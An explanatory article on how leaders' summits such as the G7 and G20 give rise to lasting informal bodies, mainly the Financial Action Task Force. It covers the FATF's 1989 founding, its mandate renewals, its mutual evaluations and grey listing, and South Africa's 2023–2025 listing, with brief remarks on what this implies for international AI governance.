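# How leaders' summits create lasting technical bodies, and what that implies for AI

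## What is a leaders' summit, and how can its communiqué create an organisation?

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are regular meetings of heads of government. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, and its members are now 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. At the end of a summit, the leaders usually publish a communiqué, a statement of what they have agreed. It is a political document and is not legally binding.

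Many of the initiatives that leaders announce this way close or fade within a few years. A few have grown into permanent organisations that write rules, examine countries' laws and move markets. The two best known, neither of which is based on a treaty, are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 launched in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 after the global financial crisis.

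### Who does the work around a summit

The G7 began in November 1975, when six leaders met at Rambouillet, near Paris. Canada joined a year later. The political scientists Vabulas and Snidal write in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020) that the participants meant the meeting as a one-time event, but its success turned it into a series. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

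The fullest account of G20 procedure is the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), an evaluation the leaders had requested a year earlier. G20 members account for about 80% of world GDP, 75% of exports and 60% of the population. They describe the group as informal, meaning that it has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat (the standing staff that prepares meetings, drafts papers and keeps the files in most international organisations). Instead, the country holding the one-year presidency does this work with its own civil servants. Since the 2011 Cannes summit, members have picked the host from five regional groups in rotation, and the previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika" to provide some continuity. Fewer than half of the members think the troika does much to follow up on past promises.

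Each leader appoints a personal representative, called a sherpa after the Himalayan guides, who negotiates with the other sherpas all year. Finance ministers and central bank governors run a separate "finance track" through their deputies. Working groups of officials from the relevant ministries sit below both. The Government of Canada (2013) describes these groups as created when needed and generally co-chaired by one advanced and one emerging economy. By 2025 the G20 had 21 of them, 15 under the sherpas and six on the finance side.

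The G20 has no charter, so much depends on which country hosts it. In July 2025, American sources told reporters that the United States would keep only the leaders' and finance tracks during its 2026 presidency and drop the groups on energy, health, commerce and the environment, according to Daily Dispatch's *US eyes back to basics revamp of G20 when it assumes presidency* (2025). The eventual plan was slightly broader. Brookings' *America's G20 opportunity* lists a working group for each of three themes (deregulation, energy and new technology) and another on trade.

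The United States left South Africa, a full member, off the invitation list for the G20's Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 and added Poland, which is not a member, The Rio Times reported in *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are not invited either, against earlier custom, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026). A year earlier, nearly all members had told the South African presidency that those three institutions should stay in the process, but they had no rule to cite when the host decided otherwise.

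### Why a communiqué has no legal force

The host circulates a first draft, members send comments, and officials negotiate the remaining disagreements in person or by video. Drafts tend to get longer in the process. In the survey on the finance track, a large majority of respondents thought drafting took too long, and more than half doubted that the general public could understand the result. The G20 decides by consensus, so any member can block a sentence. If members cannot agree on a communiqué at all, the host can publish a chair's summary, which records where they agreed and where they did not.

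A treaty binds a state because the state has formally consented to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved the text. A communiqué is a promise that leaders make to one another and to the public, and no parliament votes on it and no court enforces it. When the G7 promised to make companies report their climate risks, the trade news site edie pointed out that the communiqué was not legally binding and that each country would have to change its own policy.

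Governments keep these promises unevenly. According to *G7 France*, a book published for the 2026 summit at Évian, compliance with G7 trade commitments averaged 96% from 2020 to 2024. Compliance with the one trade commitment assessed from the 2025 Kananaskis summit, on supply chains for critical minerals, was 25% that December. One pledge is too little evidence to show a collapse, and a high average may mean only that leaders promised what they were already going to do. Only one in five G20 members rated the group effective at carrying out and monitoring its commitments. Some members told the South African G20 Presidency that they could agree on so much because none of it was binding.

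### From a paragraph to an organisation

The usual path starts with a problem that leaders agree is serious but don't know how to solve. They put a paragraph in the communiqué that tells officials to study it and report back, often by the next summit. That paragraph serves as a mandate, the written statement of what a body is for and, in many cases, how long it may exist. Leaders can easily agree to ask for a report because doing so doesn't commit their governments to its recommendations.

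Officials then form a task force. Depending on the subject, they come from finance ministries, central banks, police forces or health departments, and many already deal with their counterparts abroad. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, call this arrangement "hierarchy plus networks". Leaders set the direction, and specialists in national ministries work out the details with each other without an international bureaucracy. Manulak and Snidal attribute this to cheap communication. In 1866 a 780-word telegram to France cost the US Secretary of State, William Seward, $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. At such prices it made sense to post diplomats permanently to one city and have an organisation there coordinate. Officials can now call each other for nothing, so they have less need of such an organisation.

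Once the task force has written its recommendations, ministers or leaders endorse them. The endorsement gives the members a common text. It does not make the recommendations law in any country, but a government that ignores them is departing from something its own minister or leader accepted.

Once a task force has written its recommendations, someone has to check which members have carried them out, and the people who wrote them are best placed to do it. So ministers extend the task force for another year, or several. The checking is often done by peer review, in which officials from some members examine another member's laws and practice and usually publish what they find. Reviewing a few dozen countries takes years. By the time the reviewers reach the last country, their report on the first is out of date, and the task force has a reason to ask for another extension. The task force can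 keep going this way without anyone having to decide to found a permanent organisation.

Eventually the work becomes too much for ministry volunteers to do alongside their other duties, and an existing institution lends an office and staff. *The Importance of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* lists borrowing another organisation's bureaucracy among the main ways states run such groups without their own secretariat. The FATF's staff work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries, and the FSB's staff work at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks. The host handles payroll, premises and contracts, so the members need not create a legal entity to do so, and the host need not have any say over policy. Vabulas and Snidal give the example of the Global Forum on Migration and Development,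 whose small support unit sits inside the International Organization for Migration, which has no influence over the forum.

Few initiatives reach the last step, and some skip earlier ones. The FSB took over an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, rather than starting as a task force. Others have not reached the last step. China's G20 presidency convened a task force on the digital economy in 2016, and the G20 made it a standing working group in 2021. That same year, G20 leaders created a task force of finance and health officials on funding pandemic preparedness, which has met every year since. At the next summit, in Bali, leaders launched a Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, with initial pledges of $1.4 billion.

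Most G20 task forces have had an end date, however, and only 30% of members think they are an effective way of working. South Africa ran three in 2025, including one on AI and data governance. Later hosts will decide whether any of that work continues.

### How a treaty organisation differs

Vabulas and Snidal define an informal intergovernmental organisation by three features. It is an association of at least three states, represented by people senior enough to commit their governments, such as presidents, ministers or central bank governors. Its members share explicit expectations, perhaps written in a communiqué or memorandum, but have no treaty. They meet repeatedly without a secretariat or headquarters. A formal organisation, such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, has both a treaty and a permanent, independent staff.

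They treat these as two ends of a scale, with many real bodies in between. An organisation with a permanent secretariat but no treaty falls outside their "pure" informal type, and the FATF and the FSB are closer to the middle of the scale than to the G20. In wider usage, an informal organisation is any body that states run together without a founding treaty, whether or not it has staff. *The new terrain of global governance* uses this broader definition and finds that such bodies make up a third of all international organisations now operating.

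Governments found a treaty organisation by negotiating and signing a text, which normally takes effect only after enough states have ratified it. Ratification can take years, and one legislature can keep a major country out, as the US Senate did with the League of Nations. The resulting organisation has legal personality, meaning that it exists in law apart from its members and can hire people, own property and sign agreements in its own name. Members usually owe it money every year and must normally give formal notice to leave.

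An informal body can start work the day the communiqué comes out, because there is nothing to ratify. At first it needs only some officials' time and travel, and a member that loses interest can stop sending people. Vabulas and Snidal's *Organization without delegation* (2013) lists flexibility, speed, tight control of information, the protection of sovereignty and the need to act amid uncertainty in a crisis among the reasons for choosing this form. Candour is another reason. An article at E-International Relations notes that states created the Financial Stability Forum so that senior officials could talk more frankly than formal organisations allow. The same article observes that informal bodies strengthen executive officials against legislatures. This is their main drawback, since a finance ministry saves time by avoiding a parliamentary vote.

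Most informal organisations last, even though they are easy to abandon. Of the 149 in Vabulas and Snidal's data set, which goes back to 1815, only 19 (13%) had died without a replacement by 2017. In a separate count, 178 of 528 treaty organisations (34%) had died. Another 36 of the informal organisations had become more formal: 21 gained a secretariat, four a treaty and 11 both. Those that gained both took more than 20 years on average.

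The comparison somewhat overstates how well informal bodies survive. Many of them are young and have had less time to fail, and groups that met a few times and left no trace are the hardest to count. The data also cover only associations of ministers and leaders, leaving out the lower-level networks of technical officials that summits often set to work. Vabulas and Snidal call a body dead only after ten years without activity, so one that last met nine years ago still counts as alive.

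### Four tests

Durability and authority matter more than survival of that kind. A body is durable if it still works after its founding leaders have left office and the crisis that produced it has passed. It has authority to the extent that governments and firms act differently because of its standards or findings. Four questions help establish whether a body created by a summit has either quality.

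A body has shown it can outlast its founders when ministers who had no part in creating it renew it. Leaders who put their names to a project have a reason to keep it going, but their successors may prefer one of their own. Three quarters of G20 members say the group has become less effective over time, and they blame this partly on a lack of continuity from one year to the next.

One test of such a body is whether countries outside the founding group adopt its standards. Informal organisations are small, averaging 24 members against 37 for treaty organisations, but money, tax evasion and bank failures cross borders. If seven governments tighten their own rules, the problem may just move to other countries. Outsiders had no say in writing the rules, so if they adopt them, either the rules are useful or refusing has become damaging.

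Where no court can enforce a commitment, a government that doesn't comply has to face some other penalty, such as an embarrassing public report, warier foreign banks or the loss of its place in the group. The G20's own attempt at peer review, a Mutual Assessment Process for economic policy that began in 2009, had none of the harsher penalties. About half the members still count it among the group's most effective initiatives, though they rate the later efforts at economic coordination lower.

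The hardest test of a body is whether it survives a powerful member losing interest. The Weimar Triangle, an informal grouping of France, Germany and Poland, weakened after Poland's 2015 election brought a nationalist party to power, and in 2018 Angela Merkel was still trying to revive it. Treaty organisations often survive such periods, though weakened, because their own staff have every reason to defend them. An informal body with no staff lacks that protection, and one with borrowed staff may have some of it. For bodies that began at the G7 or the G20, the member to watch is usually the United States. A body that no major government has ever neglected hasn't yet faced this test.

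Governments have held a series of summits on AI since the first at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and in 2026 there have been proposals for an international body to set standards for the most capable models. The subject has also reached the G20. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026), a book for the Miami summit, includes "super intelligence", the American government's term for AI, among its themes, and in it China's president, Xi Jinping, calls for "just, equitable" governance of the technology. Anything leaders say about AI in a communiqué will have no legal force, just as the G7's paragraph on money laundering had none in 1989.

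## How did a paragraph in the 1989 G7 communiqué become the Financial Action Task Force?

The seven leaders who met in Paris in July 1989 gave money laundering a few lines in their communiqué. The G7's *Paris Economic Summit* (1989), issued on 16 July, has 56 numbered paragraphs, most of them about growth, trade, debt and the environment. Paragraph 52 describes a drug problem of "devastating proportions", and paragraph 53 lists eight things the governments would do about it. These included helping producer countries replace drug crops, strengthening the United Nations' drug programmes, supporting a 1990 conference on cocaine and ratifying the Vienna Convention, the UN's 1988 treaty against drug trafficking. The last was to "convene a financial action task force" of summit participants and "other countries interested in these problems".

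The 1989 paragraph gave the task force a narrow job. It was to assess how well existing cooperation prevented launderers from using banks, and to consider further steps, including changes to national laws to help courts and prosecutors in different countries assist one another. France would call the first meeting, and the report was due by April 1990, nine months later. The paragraph did not provide for any meetings after that.

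The leaders looked at banks because drug trafficking produced so much money. The United Nations estimated the worldwide proceeds at $300 billion in 1987, according to the FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history published for its thirtieth anniversary. Some countries had laws that let the authorities pursue this money, but many did not, and investigators often lost track of it at the border.

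### From three working groups to forty recommendations

According to *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations* (Zagaris, 1989), the task force first met on 18 September 1989. Eight countries had accepted invitations to join the G7 members: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. With the European Commission, that made 16 members. Officially, the eight were invited for their expertise and particular experience of money laundering (FATF, 1990). Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland also had strict bank secrecy, so rules written without them would have had an obvious gap.

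The members split into three working groups. One studied launderers' methods and tried to estimate the sums involved, another handled legal questions, and the third dealt with administrative and financial cooperation. The OECD, the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements also sent experts.

The report came out on time, and John Major, then the British finance minister, announced its publication in a written answer to Parliament on 19 April 1990 (Hansard 1990). The report contained an assessment of the problem, a review of existing measures and 40 recommendations, which became known as the Forty Recommendations. Major told MPs that the recommendations had "no formal legal status" but that the government fully endorsed them.

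When members later checked their progress, they assigned 17 of the forty recommendations to the group of legal experts. Under these, governments were to make laundering a crime, confiscate its proceeds and cooperate with foreign investigators. The other 23 were mainly about the financial system. Banks were to identify their customers, keep records, look closely at unusual transactions and run internal programmes against laundering. Much of this was new. Banks had often had no duty to ask where a trafficker's money came from, and in some countries they would have broken secrecy law by telling the police.

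### Why the task force did not disband

By April 1990 the officials had done what the leaders asked, but they kept meeting because their own governments had not yet carried out the recommendations. A second round of work, again under a French chair, ran until June 1991. Each member filled in a yes-or-no form on whether it had implemented, or meant to implement, each recommendation. The answers gave a poor picture of progress, so the members replaced the form with a detailed questionnaire and agreed on mutual evaluations, the FATF's version of peer review.

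The FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992) gives the results of the new questionnaire. All but two members had signed the Vienna Convention, but only ten had ratified it. A slight majority had specific laws against laundering drug money, and very few had made it a crime to launder the proceeds of anything else. About a quarter required financial institutions to report suspicions, while some still forbade them from doing so. In about half the countries, a bank could warn the customer that it was passing information to the authorities. These governments had written or endorsed the rules themselves and had already done two years' work.

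In June 1991 the members' finance ministers, or other responsible ministers, decided to continue the task force for at least three more years. They gave it four tasks with no natural end: check members' progress, encourage other countries to adopt the recommendations, keep the rules up to date and ease daily cooperation between investigators. The G7 leaders, meeting in London the next month, welcomed the work but did not have to set its terms.

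The later renewals followed the same pattern. Governments extended the original nine-month assignment by one year and then by three. The legal scholar Sara De Vido, in Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), treats the whole period from 1989 to 1994 as a single first mandate.

| Decision | Term | Members then |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989, G7 leaders | One report, due April 1990 | 16 |
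| June 1991, members' ministers | At least three years | 26 |
| 1994, after a review of the mission | Five years | 28 |
| April 1998, members' ministers | Five years, 1999–2004 | 28 |
| May 2004, members' ministers | Eight years, to 2012 | 33 |
| April 2012, members' ministers | Eight years, to 2020 | 36 |
| April 2019, members' ministers | Open-ended | 38 |

All seven leaders who founded the FATF had left office by the time its 1999 term began. Sosuke Uno of Japan resigned within weeks of the Paris summit, and Helmut Kohl, the last of the seven in office, lost the German election in September 1998. No founder was therefore in office to protect the project when it was renewed in 2004, 2012 and 2019, so the FATF easily passes the first test of durability.

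It is harder to say that the task force outlived its founding crisis, because the drug trade never went away. In February 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, told the FATF that laundering probably amounted to between 2% and 5% of world GDP. Estimates that large would have made it awkward for a minister to declare the work finished.

### A rotating chair and a borrowed office

France held the FATF presidency for the first two years. Switzerland took over in June 1991, and the presidency then passed to a different member each year. Early presidents came from Australia, Britain and the Netherlands. Later ones came from Hong Kong, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, Russia and, in 2019, China, none of which had a seat at the start. Rotation made each of these governments partly responsible for the FATF's success for a year, but it also replaced presidents just as they had learned the job.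 A steering group of the past, current and next presidencies and the working-group chairs provided some continuity, and in 2008 the members added a vice-president who would become president the following year.

The permanent staff also gave the FATF continuity. In September 1991 it set up a small secretariat inside the OECD in Paris, with three full-time employees. By 2019 the secretariat had 50, from more than 20 countries, and members also lent officials from their own ministries. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, written before the June 2023 plenary, gives a later figure of 71, including officials on loan. Salaries took €9.35 million of the €12.9 million budget. Split equally among the 39 members at the time, the budget would have come to about €330,000 each.

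Member countries fund the FATF by a formula borrowed from the OECD, with an equal basic fee for each country plus an amount in proportion to its size. The OECD provides the staff, but under the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), they take their instructions from the FATF's president, and the plenary, the meeting of all members, appoints the executive secretary who leads them.

National ministries still supply most of the labour, and it doesn't appear in the budget. About 150 experts took part in all of 1991–92. By 2019, some 700 delegates were attending each of three plenary weeks a year and working through an average of 180 papers.

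### New subjects

The FATF was created in response to the drug trade, and in 1996 it extended its Forty Recommendations to the proceeds of serious crime in general. The larger change came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the end of October the FATF met in Washington and issued eight Special Recommendations against terrorist financing, later adding a ninth. It called on countries to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets.

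The new task fitted the FATF only loosely. Laundering starts with criminal money, while a terrorist can use wages or charitable donations, and the sums are small. The hijackers spent an estimated $500,000 on the attacks. The FATF acknowledged in a 2010 brochure that it is extremely hard to detect a particular plot by watching bank transactions, but saw more hope of detecting the larger sums that a terrorist organisation needs to keep running. The FATF probably got the job because governments were in a hurry that autumn and it already had members, an office and a set of rules that banks were learning to follow. A new body would have needed months just to agree on its membership.

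The wider remit then helped to extend the FATF's mandate. In May 2004, ministers renewed it for eight years. No earlier term had been longer than five years. The ministers cited the addition of terrorist financing and the need for stability and continuity, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004).

In 2012 the FATF added rules against proliferation financing, meaning money for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mainly because of Iran and North Korea. Its own research on the subject had led first to guidance and then to these rules, which are binding to the extent that any FATF standards are. In the same revision the FATF merged the special recommendations into the main list, which brought the total back to 40. It extended its rules to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2018 and 2019.

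Summits did not have to approve each of these additions. The mandate allows the FATF to take on new tasks that its members agree on, provided that it has something particular to contribute and doesn't duplicate work elsewhere. It can also respond to threats identified by the UN Security Council, the G20 or the FATF itself. Being able to identify new problems to work on gives a body a considerable advantage when its term comes up for renewal.

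### How the standards reached countries with no seat

Ten members joined in 1990–91, among them Hong Kong, Turkey and the Gulf Co-operation Council, and Iceland and Singapore followed. In 1992, with 28 members, including every OECD country, the FATF decided not to expand further for the time being so that meetings would stay workable.

The FATF admitted no one else until 1999–2000, when Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined. After that it chose countries for their strategic importance and regional balance: Russia and South Africa in 2003, China in 2007, India and South Korea around 2010, Malaysia in 2016 and Israel in 2018. Saudi Arabia became the 39th member in June 2019 and Indonesia the 40th in October 2023. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.

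The FATF's forty members cannot by themselves close off a financial system of some 200 jurisdictions to money launderers. (The FATF uses "jurisdiction" because some places with their own financial laws, such as the Cayman Islands, are not states.) At first, individual members approached financial centres they had ties with, and the FATF gave priority to the Caribbean, the Pacific and Central and Eastern Europe. From 1993, the countries of each region began to form their own bodies modelled on the FATF. In February 1998 the FATF adopted a policy of strengthening these bodies, starting with those in the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and the Council of Europe (Commonwealth Secretariat, *Combating Money Laundering*).

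There were eight regional bodies by 2010, covering more than 180 jurisdictions, and nine by 2019, covering 205. The FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025) also gives nine bodies and more than 200 jurisdictions. Haiti takes part through the Caribbean body, and Nauru and Bhutan through the Asia/Pacific one. Each regional body endorses the FATF's recommendations and runs mutual evaluations of its own members. This moved much of the checking to people who knew the region, and the FATF did not have to admit 160 more governments.

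Those governments got less than full membership. A regional body is an "associate member", which may attend even the closed sessions of the plenary and contribute to drafting. The plenary itself consists of the full members, who decide by consensus, and the FATF alone sets the standards. In 2019 it had 36 countries and territories as full members, fewer than one in five of the jurisdictions that had promised to follow its rules. Many more now attend, with 146 jurisdictions present in person over three plenaries, according to *About the FATF*, a summary of the 2024–25 annual report by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

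The FATF has an unusually strong record on paper on the second test, whether outsiders adopt the standards. But the figure of 200 counts political commitments, and the FATF acknowledges that countries with weaker regulators struggle to carry them out. The figure also doesn't distinguish governments that wanted help against organised crime from those that feared the FATF's public lists of deficient countries, which began in 2000.

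Other institutions spread the rules further. The IMF and the World Bank use the FATF's method when they assess their own members. The FATF cannot make law, but the UN Security Council can, and all five of its permanent members belong to the FATF. In March 2019 the Council, under French leadership, adopted Resolution 2462, which obliges all states to make every form of terrorist financing a crime. This was already an FATF principle, and Marshall Billingslea, then the FATF's president, said that members had now secured it as binding international law.

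### An organisation with no founding treaty

The FATF operates under a mandate that its ministers approve and that "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members "commit" to implement the recommendations and to undergo evaluation, but the mandate contains no penalty for a member that does neither, and no procedure for leaving the FATF or closing it down.

De Vido points out that the FATF's 2012 mandate carefully avoids the language of a treaty. The members are never called "parties", and the FATF produces recommendations. Yet it has a plenary of all members, a smaller steering group and a secretariat, which is the usual structure of an international organisation. It meets three times a year, issues documents in its own name and has led its members to change their laws. It also drafted its own mandate, which its members' ministers endorsed. De Vido found no case of ministers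 rejecting a document that the FATF had adopted.

Seven heads of government and the president of the European Commission established the FATF in the 1989 communiqué, and most of today's members had no part in it. The 2012 and 2019 mandates nevertheless both say that the ministers of its member jurisdictions established it. This wording presents a G7 project as belonging to all its members, which is a fair description of how the FATF now works, though it misdescribes the events of 1989.

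De Vido calls such bodies "soft organizations" and thinks some are becoming organisations in practice. Because their legal status is uncertain, it is unclear whether the FATF itself, or only the governments behind it, could be responsible under international law if it wronged a country. When De Vido wrote, no international court had considered the question. De Vido also notes that these informal bodies are effective but lack transparency and accountability.

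### What ministers gained from expiry dates, and from dropping them

For thirty years the FATF had a fixed-term mandate and would have ceased to exist if ministers had not renewed it. This suited them in several ways. A term of a few years was easy to agree to, since a doubtful finance ministry could assume the commitment would lapse. The expiry dates also forced reviews. The FATF spent part of 1993–94 and of 1997–98 re-examining its mission and programme before ministers extended it, and they could change its tasks with each new term. Officials who wanted another term had to show results by a known date, and each renewal required a new set of ministers to endorse the work.

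The FATF's fixed terms became a bigger drawback as the organisation grew. A body with a five-year life has difficulty recruiting specialists or planning a round of evaluations that takes most of a decade. The longer terms of 2004 and 2012 reduced this problem but did not remove it. By then few people probably expected the FATF to close, so the expiry date was becoming less of a threat but still caused some inconvenience.

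Ministers removed the end date from the FATF's mandate in Washington on 12 April 2019. Their declaration described the FATF as having evolved from a temporary forum into a sustained commitment, and the FATF (2019) explained that the threats it dealt with were enduring. Ministers also lengthened the president's term to two years and agreed on a new way to share costs. In exchange for the open-ended mandate, they would meet every two years from 2022 to set priorities and, where necessary, revise the mandate. They met in 2022 and 2024.

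The change matters most if a large member turns against the FATF. Under a fixed term, a government that wanted to end or shrink the body could refuse to agree to its renewal. Now the FATF continues unless its members act, and if ministers decide by consensus, as the plenary does, a single supporter could block an attempt to close it. A hostile member can still weaken it by refusing to pay, send people or agree to new standards.

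The United States held the FATF presidency when the mandate became open-ended. The same administration had taken the country out of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 2018. Billingslea, its appointee, listed the open-ended mandate first among the advances of the American term. The administration's dislike of international bodies evidently did not extend to one that had no treaty, cost very little and put pressure on Iran and North Korea.

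## How do the FATF's reviews and lists make countries comply?

The FATF puts pressure on governments in two stages. It first publishes the results of a country's mutual evaluation. If the results are poor and the government is slow to improve them, the FATF adds the country to a public list, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business there.

### How a mutual evaluation works

Planning for a mutual evaluation starts at least 18 months before the plenary debates the result. Under the procedures of the FATF (2024), five or six assessors carry out the evaluation, most of them officials from other member countries. They must include a lawyer, a specialist in finance and someone from law enforcement, and all must first pass a training course. Each member must supply a quota of assessors and reviewers. Any member that falls short by June 2031, when the current round of evaluations ends, will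 have to pay for the missing labour.

Seven months before the assessors arrive, the government sends them its new laws and an account of the risks it faces. Other countries report how helpful the government has been when their investigators asked for information. The assessors then send the government a draft of their legal findings, which it can contest before the visit. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the ratings.

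The assessors rate each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they compare the country's laws with each of the FATF's 40 recommendations and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers and confiscating criminal money, and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness if it has a model law against laundering but no convictions under it.

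The assessors' visit takes 13 to 16 working days, and they spend nine or ten of those meeting ministries, police, supervisors and banks. They can ask to see bankers without a government official in the room. The host government has to give them an office and guard against listening devices. Before leaving, the assessors give officials a written summary of their preliminary findings.

At least 29 more weeks pass before the plenary. The government comments on two drafts and meets the assessors to settle remaining disagreements. Three reviewers from countries other than the assessors' check the second draft but cannot change it. The plenary then spends three or four hours on the report, mostly on a short list of disputed points. It can change the text only by consensus, so a government that dislikes its ratings can't overturn them with the support of just a few other governments.

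The FATF publishes the final report with a list of the most important reforms, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. The next steps depend on the country's marks.

| Follow-up | Which countries | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | All others | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced | Five "partially compliant" ratings, one "non-compliant", one "low" outcome or six "moderate" ones | Experts from other members check its progress after three years |
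| Review group | Fifteen failing ratings on the recommendations, three of them on six core recommendations, six "low" outcomes, or nine "low" or "moderate" ones with at least two "low" | The country normally has one year to improve before the FATF considers listing it |

Any one of the conditions is enough to send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group. A failing rating means partially compliant or non-compliant. A government that holds up publication of its report also goes to the group, so it can't avoid review by hiding a bad result.

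### From the list of 2000 to the grey list

In June 2000 the FATF published its first list of "non-cooperative countries and territories". The list had 15 entries, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None was an FATF member, and the FATF had judged them by 25 criteria it wrote for the purpose. It added eight more in 2001. It also called for countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

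Many of the 23 changed their laws quickly. Russia came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. But governments on the list resented being told what to do by a group that had not examined its own members in the same way, and the FATF agreed to stop adding names while the IMF and the World Bank tried out joint assessments. It removed the last country, Myanmar, in October 2006.

The G20 revived public listing. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, its leaders asked the FATF to publish a list of high-risk countries by February 2010, and the FATF met the deadline. The new system was based on evaluations of both members and non-members, and Greece, an FATF member, was among the first countries listed.

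A country in the review group moves towards the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", if it does not improve enough in its year of grace. Officials agree on an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks for a high-level political commitment. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the FATF names the country in a public statement. It describes the country as cooperating and does not ask anyone to act against it.

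If a country rejects its plan or falls far behind on it, the FATF can put it on the black list. The FATF then asks members to tell their banks to apply extra checks to customers from that country, and if that fails, it can call for countermeasures, such as restrictions on business with the country. Since 2010, it has called for countermeasures almost only against Iran and North Korea. Myanmar returned to the black list in 2022, but the FATF called only for extra checks.

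The FATF updates both lists at its plenaries in February, June and October. To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then host at least five officials, usually for two days, who check that the reforms are working and likely to last.

### Why banks pay attention

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the effect of the lists "unofficial market enforcement". It starts with banking law. Most countries require banks to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, but leave the banks to work out which ones are risky. Regulators fine banks that do this badly. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse put fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021 and cited a $1.1 billion penalty against Standard Chartered.

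The grey list gives a compliance officer a public, simple and defensible measure of a country's risk. Many banks keep such country ratings in automated systems, which they typically update only when the FATF publishes its decision, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026). A payment from a newly listed country may then take longer and cost more. A large bank may also close the accounts it holds for small banks there, because the fees no longer cover the cost of the checks. Small banks get access to dollars and euros through these accounts, called correspondent accounts.

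No law obliges most banks to do any of this. The European Union is a partial exception, where banks must apply extra checks to business with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which closely follows the FATF's.

The costs then create domestic pressure to comply. Banks rarely ask for more regulation, but Morse found banking associations in listed countries pressing their governments to adopt the FATF's rules. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad did the same. Foreign lending to Philippine banks changed little when the country was first listed, but fell sharply after the FATF threatened to move it to a more severe level.

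### South Africa, 2019 to 2025

South Africa had been an FATF member for 16 years when assessors examined it in 2019. They found weaknesses in law enforcement, the courts and the records of who really owns companies, according to EWN's *FATF says SA has made significant progress in improving money laundering* (2025). A report in October 2021 listed 12 shortcomings and concluded that the country's legal framework could not deal with the risks it faced. Many of the problems went back to "state capture", the South African name for the looting of public institutions by politically connected businesspeople under President Jacob Zuma. The tax agency, SARS, was also damaged during that period, according to its own *South Africa's exit from the FATF grey list* (2025).

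Parliament passed a package of legal amendments in December 2022, too late to keep South Africa off the grey list. The plenary listed the country in February 2023 with an action plan of 22 items. The reforms that followed brought more businesses under the Financial Intelligence Centre Act, the main law against money laundering, tightened the reporting of suspicious transactions and made company ownership more transparent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The FATF also wanted to see the laws used. When it eventually removed South Africa from the list, one of the reasons it gave was a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering.

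South Africa's government had completed all 22 items by June 2025 (SAnews, *Cabinet welcomes South Africa's removal from FATF greylist*, 2025). That month the FATF approved final visits to South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso (National Treasury, *Treasury on FATF greylisting progress*, 2025). Reviewers visited South Africa at the end of July, and the plenary removed it from the list on 24 October, after 32 months (National Treasury, *South Africa exiting FATF greylist on 24 October 2025*, 2025).

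South Africa is one of the FATF's strongest cases. It is a large democracy that accepted outside reviewers for nearly three years and changed how its prosecutors worked, with no legal duty to do either. Removal from the list certifies that a government has carried out its plan, but nobody knows how much money laundering in Johannesburg has fallen. A country can also be listed again, as Panama was, and South Africa's next evaluation is due in 2026–27.

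### How much does a listing cost?

Estimates of the cost of being listed vary widely, mainly because the FATF lists countries that already have problems. Investors might be leaving anyway because of corruption or a recession.

Early studies found that blacklisting had little effect. Kudrle (2009) looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found no systematic effect on their share of cross-border banking. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used monthly counts of payments on SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Payments to a country fell by 7–10% after it was listed, while payments from it showed no consistent change. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found a larger effect. In a sample of 39 countries, ten of them listed, listing was associated with a drop of around 15–16% in foreign bank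 lending.

The best-known estimate is from an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF listed a country. This is a share of quarterly GDP, so the sum is smaller than 7.6% of a year's output. When estimated separately, direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows, such as bank loans, each fell by about 3% of GDP.

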